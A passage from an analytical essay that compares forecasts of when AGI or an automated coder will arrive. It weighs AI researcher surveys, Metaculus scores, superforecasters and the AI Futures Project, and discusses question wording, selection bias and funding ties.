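The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from METR's task lengths. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the inputs for each method himself, and the group acknowledges in its update that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. Lifland set his own date later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Their colleague Brendan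 Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and put it at 60%.

The group also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that progress had been 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

From August, the AI Futures Project stated explicitly that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. It admitted it had been unclear about this before. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks regulation or a voluntary pause is fairly likely should therefore expect a later date than the published ones. The assumption matters especially to people campaigning for a slowdown, because if they succeed, the date they quote will be wrong.

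### Scoring the claims

Qureshi's text and the AI Futures Project's dates are the main claims to score for 2026. They are little evidence of what campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI, or course providers such as BlueDot Impact, told the public that year. Individual supporters could be more alarmed than 80,000 Hours. In comments on the forum post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, one person recommends donating to PauseAI as a way to cope with the threat. Another puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at far below 1 in 10,000.

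The table's second column gives each benchmark's probability for the end of Qureshi's ten years. The last two columns give the years between the April dates for an automated coder and each benchmark's date for AGI. Because an automated coder and AGI are different events, a positive number does not by itself mean the claim was ahead.

| Benchmark and its 50% date | Chance of AGI by February 2036 (Qureshi: "plausible") | Kokotajlo, automated coder in mid-2028 | Lifland, automated coder in mid-2030 |
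|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, February: 2033 | over 50% | 5 years earlier | 3 years earlier |
| Metaculus AGI question, March: September 2032 | over 50% | 4 years earlier | 2 years earlier |
| Expert panel, April to May, if AGI comes before 2100: 2050 | – | 22 years earlier | 20 years earlier |
| Expert panel, overall: about 2057 | under 20% | 29 years earlier | 27 years earlier |

80,000 Hours' introduction made a milder claim than most safety leaders believed. Most of them thought AGI was more likely than not within ten years, on a definition that includes most physical jobs. 80,000 Hours told newcomers only that a less demanding kind of AGI was plausible in that time. The introduction's phrase "a decent chance" could mean 60%, so it doesn't contradict the safety leaders' view, but few readers would take it that way. It is unclear whether 80,000 Hours was being cautious about persuading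 newcomers or stating its own view.

Of the benchmarks in the table, only the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel might make the introduction look bold. If the panel's 20% by 2039 built up evenly from 2026, it would be about 15% by early 2036. That is low for "a decent chance", but it is above the 10% at which Qureshi thinks preparation is worthwhile, and her kind of AGI should arrive before the panel's kind. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, whose 50% date for HLMI was 2042, fall between the panel and the safety leaders. The commenter's 1 in 10,000 is far below the forecasts of the experts he believed agreed with him.

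The difference in milestones could explain most of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and those of the safety leaders and Metaculus. Programming is only part of AI research, and AI research is only one occupation, so an automated coder should come before AGI. The group has a separate milestone for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Halstead thinks a delay of more than five years between the automated coder and this milestone would be quite unlikely once AI also speeds up chip production. If the delay were two years, Kokotajlo's date would imply such an AI in mid-2030 and Lifland's in mid-2032. The safety leaders' median for AGI excluding physical work was somewhere between 2030 and 2032, so the two forecasters' dates would roughly match theirs.

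The same adjustment hardly affects the comparison with the expert panel. Adding the full five years to Lifland's date gives 2035, which is still 15 years before the panel's conditional date and 22 years before its overall date.

Differences in definition probably don't explain the gap between the panel and the safety leaders either. The panel's standard is easier because it leaves out physical work, but harder because AI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every office job and then convince a majority of the panel. Nobody has asked the same people about both definitions, but there is a hint in the 2019 survey of researchers, where a much easier milestone still left the 50% date at about 2060. A reader of the summit survey suggested that its answers were much less spread out than those of AI researchers because it asked about "90%" of jobs instead of "all". The reply was that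 the two surveys had asked different people, which fits the 2019 result better.

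## How reliable the surveys and platforms are as standards of comparison

Nobody can check the AGI forecasts yet, but the groups that made them have also made forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and these give some idea of how far to trust them. For example, a prediction in the summer of 2022 that AI would write good school history essays within a year would have been correct, and about two years earlier than the surveyed AI researchers expected. It also matters whether a group's answers are consistent with one another, and whether the people who answer or run the surveys have a stake in the result.

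### Forecasts that have come due

AI Impacts asks its respondents about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, as well as about human-level AI. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts for 32 such tasks. He compared the year AI first managed each task with the year by which the median respondent had given it a 50% chance. By his count, six tasks came earlier than forecast and six later. Respondents had been 90% sure of only one thing that failed to happen, which was that AI would beat the best human players of *Angry Birds*. His table includes three tasks that AI managed up to a year late, which he seems to have counted as on time.

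The 2022 respondents did much worse. Alexander found that AI had managed nine of the tasks by June 2023, all sooner than respondents expected. For eight of the nine, they had put the chance of this happening so early below 10%. Some of the tasks had been done before the survey began. An AI program beat leading poker professionals in 2019, for example, but respondents put that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT managed another five within months of the survey, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

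The timing of the check accounts for part of this contrast. None of the 2022 forecasts named a year before 2024, so any task achieved by June 2023 was early and none could yet be late. The eight tasks achieved despite a forecast chance below 10% are harder to explain this way, because 32 tasks should produce about three such surprises at most. Alexander also grades two tasks inconsistently. He counts transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as achieved when grading the 2016 forecasts but not when grading those of 2022. Counting both as achieved throughout would make the 2022 respondents look slightly worse, while counting neither would leave only four early arrivals for the 2016 respondents.

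Levermore (2023) graded the 2016 forecasts separately and disagreed with Alexander's list of achievements only about the history essay. He judged that AI had managed ten of the tasks by February 2023, while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts scored worse when he lengthened or shortened every predicted timeline by a factor of 1.5, or shuffled the dates among the tasks. So researchers in 2016 had a fair idea of the general pace and some idea of which tasks would come first.

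Alexander suspects that the 2016 respondents were partly lucky. People without a detailed view may pick a delay that sounds reasonable, such as six years for a problem that seems hard but not hopeless, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same delay. If so, the 2016 answers looked good because progress happened to match the usual delays, and the 2022 answers looked bad because progress had sped up.

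Assessments of a forecast can vary with who makes them, as they do for the forecast of when AI would write simple Python code. According to 80,000 Hours, respondents in 2022 expected this around 2027, but AI could perhaps do it in 2023 and definitely by 2024. Alexander gives 2025 for the forecast and 2021 for the achievement. The forecast dates probably differ because he used only the respondents who named years, while 80,000 Hours used a graph that also includes respondents who gave probabilities. The achievement dates may differ because the task is stricter than it sounds. The AI has to write concise, readable code for an algorithm such as quicksort, given only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples. By either account, the researchers' date was three or four years too late.

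Other groups have made errors in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that its median expert appeared to be underestimating AI progress. One sign was that a model nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast for software tasks while the survey was still open. 80,000 Hours says events have disproved the 2022 superforecasters' predictions about growth in the computing power used for training, though it gives no figures. That could affect the superforecasters' view of AGI if they expected computing power to drive progress. Hadshar put some of their forecasts into Cotra's biological anchors model, which gave about a 20% chance that the necessary computing power would be affordable by 2050. Faster growth would raise that figure. However, the superforecasters' median of 2060 did not come from the model, so their error doesn't show how far to move that median.

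### The record on Metaculus

Metaculus has many more forecasts that have come due, and grades them by a fixed rule. For yes-or-no questions it uses the *Brier score*:

*Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random gets 0.33 on average.

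A claim that Metaculus's AI forecasts were "near chance" relied on a score of 0.237 for a small set of questions. Metaculus responded with a larger set of 64 AI questions, on which its users' combined forecasts scored 0.207. A version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182.

A score of 0.207 is compatible with good forecasting on hard questions, although it is only slightly better than 0.25. Even an excellent forecaster cannot get close to zero on uncertain questions. If an event has a 40% chance of happening, someone who correctly says 40% will score 0.24 on average. Metaculus ran a simulation in which its forecasts were perfectly *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that events with a forecast of 70% happen 70% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207.

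It is also compatible with little skill, because a constant forecast of 50% is easy to beat. If 29% of the questions had resolved "yes", a person who answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.206 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

The evidence from questions with a numerical answer, such as a date, is more relevant to AGI. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier scores for every possible cut-off ("by 2027?", "by 2028?" and so on). Its users scored 0.096 on 88 AI questions, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. A staff member said in the comments that users had been overconfident on their worst questions, and that the platform's calibration charts showed this too. If users are also overconfident on the AGI question, its quartiles are too close together.

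Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts, as a commenter pointed out when asking for the data. Staff directed the commenter to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code. Alexander cites a separate analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, which covers 1,373 yes-or-no questions. In it, Metaculus users beat a simple rule that extrapolates from past frequencies, but by a smaller margin on the 56 AI questions (0.88) than on all questions (1.25). AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may choose harder questions about it.

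### From short-range accuracy to AGI dates

Levermore doubts that accuracy over a few years is a good guide to accuracy over decades, and Metaculus makes a similar point about its own record. The platform's AI questions cover company funding, new laws and export bans as well as technical progress, so someone can be good at predicting all of these and still be badly wrong about AGI.

The record on short-range tasks isn't enough to correct the 2022 survey's date of 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents typically expected the ChatGPT tasks to take about five years, and they took about three months. If researchers' forecasts are always five years too late, the corrected date is 2054. If they overestimate every delay by the same factor, that factor is 20, and HLMI should have arrived in 2024. Neither correction is believable, and the record doesn't show which date between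 them is right.

Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than researchers expected at writing and coding but more slowly at robotics and games. HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, so its date depends on the slowest ones. A claim about AI that can do most office work depends much more on writing and coding. The researchers' recent errors therefore support an early date for AI that does office work more than they support one for HLMI.

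Alexander warns that people who distrust a forecast tend to correct it only in the direction they already favour. Some remember that ChatGPT surprised experts, and others remember decades of overoptimism about AI. He concluded in 2023 that the forecasts were poor but that most people's improvised alternatives would be worse. This seems right for anyone with only a general suspicion of bias, but it is less convincing for the 2022 task forecasts, where the error is documented and all in one direction.

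### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

In every AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers all occupations, is more than 60 years later than the date for HLMI, which covers all tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

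The instruction about disruption probably explains little of the 69-year difference between the medians, because researchers would have to think it quite likely that a catastrophe will halt science for generations, and there is no sign that they do. Having to think of a very hard job is a more plausible cause, since it could bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

Even so, it can't be the whole explanation, because respondents also gave late dates for single jobs. 80,000 Hours notes that the median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Among respondents asked about HLMI, the median chance for the same year was 30%. Machines that can do every task can do an AI researcher's job, so the chance for that job should have been at least 30%. If respondents saw the questions in the order Grace and colleagues describe them, they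 gave this estimate before reaching the question about the last job. Asking about occupations seems to push dates later even before respondents consider the hardest one.

80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that machines could technically do. But both questions told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage. The jobs they named as the last to be automated don't fit the suggestion either. When Grace and colleagues sorted these answers into standard categories, the largest was computing and mathematics with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many AI researchers apparently expect work like their own to be among the last automated.

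The remaining explanation, which 80,000 Hours mentions last, is that respondents were not thinking carefully about the questions. Alexander makes a similar point with a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". People with firm opinions gave the same answer to both versions, but people who made up an answer on the spot reacted to the word. Most AI researchers have no firm opinion about when human-level AI will arrive, so the wording of a question strongly influences their answers.

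### Years or probabilities

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents give probabilities or years. In the 2023 survey, asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the expected wait for HLMI. According to AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, showed the same pattern in tests before the 2016 survey, so the effect is not limited to AI researchers. AI Impacts doesn't know which way of asking gives more reliable answers.

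The effect of the question's form also varies by task. Levermore compared the two forms for ten of the 2016 tasks. Asking for probabilities instead of years gave a later forecast for five tasks, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. The difference could be large. Respondents who named years gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-40 song within ten years, but those who gave a probability for ten years put it at 27.5%.

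One possible reason is that uncertain people find both "20 years" and "30%" comfortable answers, because the first is a round number and the second sounds cautious. The two answers imply different forecasts, but each respondent saw only one form of the question and so couldn't notice the conflict. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Forecasters are also subject to such effects. The superforecasters' median of 2060 in the tournament is hard to reconcile with the 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in their follow-up survey, and Hadshar's calculation with Cotra's model gives about 35% by 2070. The three figures concern somewhat different events, and the model also uses Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power is needed, which the superforecasters may not share. Still, a writer could cite any of these widely differing figures as "the superforecasters' view".

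### Choosing the wording that suits

People who quote the 2023 survey have even more dates to choose from, because every date in the table is a 50% date from the same set of answers.

| Reading of the 2023 survey | 50% date | Gap from a claim of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, respondents who named years | 2040 | 5 years |
| Every task, all respondents | 2047 | 12 years |
| Every task, respondents who gave probabilities | 2057 | 22 years |
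| Tasks and occupations combined, median respondent | 2073 | 38 years |
| Every occupation, all respondents | 2116 | 81 years |

An outreach writer could choose 2040 and a critic 2116, and both could truthfully attribute the date to AI researchers. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Grilo (2025) drew attention to a late estimate by quoting Adamczewski's combined summary, and offered to bet $10,000 against superintelligent AI by the end of 2028. His emphasis was reasonable, because people had quoted the task date much more often. Adamczewski says that the lack of a single headline result left room for "selective interpretations".

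Adamczewski recommends giving the 20% and 80% probability years instead of the median, which conveys the uncertainty much better. But this hides how much the answers differed between questions, because a reader would not learn that respondents asked about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047. It seems better to quote the task and occupation dates side by side and say that nobody can explain the difference.

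The combined summary also shows that at least a quarter of the individual curves reach a roughly 100% chance of full automation by 2103. One commenter on Grilo's post thought such confidence disqualified these respondents as experts, and Grilo agreed that they were overconfident.

### Who chooses to answer

A survey can mislead if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to answer it. To reduce this risk in their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues offered payment, sent several reminders and described the topic vaguely. Their response rate of 15% is not unusual, since an analysis they cite of other online surveys would predict about 10% for one with over 20,000 invitations. Very few respondents skipped questions, so skipping can't have changed the results much.

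The invitations did not fully hide the survey's topic. They named some of the organisers and their institutions, and linked to earlier surveys, which had become well known by 2023. A researcher with strong views could easily have found out what the survey was about.

The comparison of respondents with non-respondents is reassuring about the characteristics it covered, such as career stage and citations. But researchers who expect AGI sooner could still be more likely to reply than similar researchers who expect it later.

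Better evidence is that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the timing of HLMI. Even if all of them gave early dates and should not have been in the sample, dropping the earliest 7.6% of respondents who named years would move the median only from 20 years to about 23, using linear interpolation. A small group of enthusiasts therefore can't account for the survey's date, though a milder tendency toward early dates across the whole sample still could.

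No similar test is possible for Metaculus, because it has no list of invited people to compare its users with. Anyone can join, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI. That interest could make them biased or better informed, and we can't tell which from their forecasts alone. Samotsvety's 2022 estimates give a rough idea of how large the effect could be, since members with a background in effective altruism raised the group's 20-year figure by six percentage points.

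Collections of published predictions have a worse problem, a bias toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains that "AI will not arrive by 2029" is easier to leave out than "AI will arrive by 2029" because it looks less like a prediction. One collection, for example, included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not Mitch Kapor, who bet against him. Surveys avoid this bias by asking every respondent for a forecast.

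### Links between forecasters and campaigners

Some of the people behind the benchmarks also promote AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's conference booklet *Participants & Attendees Beneficial AI 2017* names the physicist Anthony Aguirre as a co-founder of both the institute and Metaculus. In 2023, the institute published the letter calling for a pause in AI development.

A founder with these interests could influence which questions a platform features, how it words them and who hears about the platform. If many early users came from circles already worried about AI, the median forecast could be too early without anyone intending it. But Aguirre's two roles do not show that either happened, and a founder doesn't decide what thousands of users predict. The median AGI date also moved more than three years later during 2025, even though AI safety organisations were arguing that AGI could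 come soon.

AI Impacts has closer ties to the movement. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped fund the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In their acknowledgements, Grace and colleagues thank Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and two co-founders of the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. The 2019 survey is only partly independent, because Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang worked on it and AI Impacts also lists them as collaborators on the 2016 survey. The grading of old forecasts is partly in-house too. Levermore's grading appeared on AI Impacts' website after two of its researchers had commented on a draft.

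These ties could affect which topics the surveys cover and which results get the most attention. Putting the HLMI date before the FAOL date, for example, makes researchers sound less sceptical. The ties are much less likely to have changed the answers, which came from thousands of researchers outside these organisations. Grace and colleagues also registered their 2023 analysis in advance and published the anonymised data, which Adamczewski used to produce a 50% date 26 years later than theirs. And for most of the period the survey dates were around 2060, which someone trying to create alarm would be unlikely to invent.

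### Matching the benchmark to the claim

No benchmark is best for every claim, partly because each measures something different.

| Subject of the claim | Most suitable benchmark | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What AI researchers expect | AI Impacts survey, with both HLMI and FAOL | Wording moves the date by decades |
| When a general AI system will exist | Metaculus AGI question on the day of the claim | Self-selected users, and a test that includes robotics |
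| What leading people in AI safety believe | The 2026 summit survey | Weak evidence about when AGI will actually arrive |
| When AI will transform the economy | Superforecasters' follow-up answers from 2022 to 2023 | Too old for most recent claims |
| What AI will do in the next few years | Task forecasts by researchers and expert panels | Recent forecasts were mostly too late |

It makes sense to compare a claim about AGI itself with both the researcher surveys and Metaculus, because their likely errors are in opposite directions. Researchers have recently expected progress later than it came, while Metaculus may attract people who expect it too early. A claim with an earlier date than both forecasts is early by either standard. If the date falls between them, whether the claim counts as early depends on which group one trusts, and neither has a record on AGI that could show which is more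 reliable.

Small gaps between a timeline claim and these forecasts should not count as disagreement. The 2023 survey's HLMI date was 2047, but it moved to 2040 or 2057 depending on the form of the answer, so a claim within seven to ten years of 2047 roughly agrees with the researchers. For Metaculus, the margin should be narrower, about two years, because its AGI median has moved almost that far within three months.
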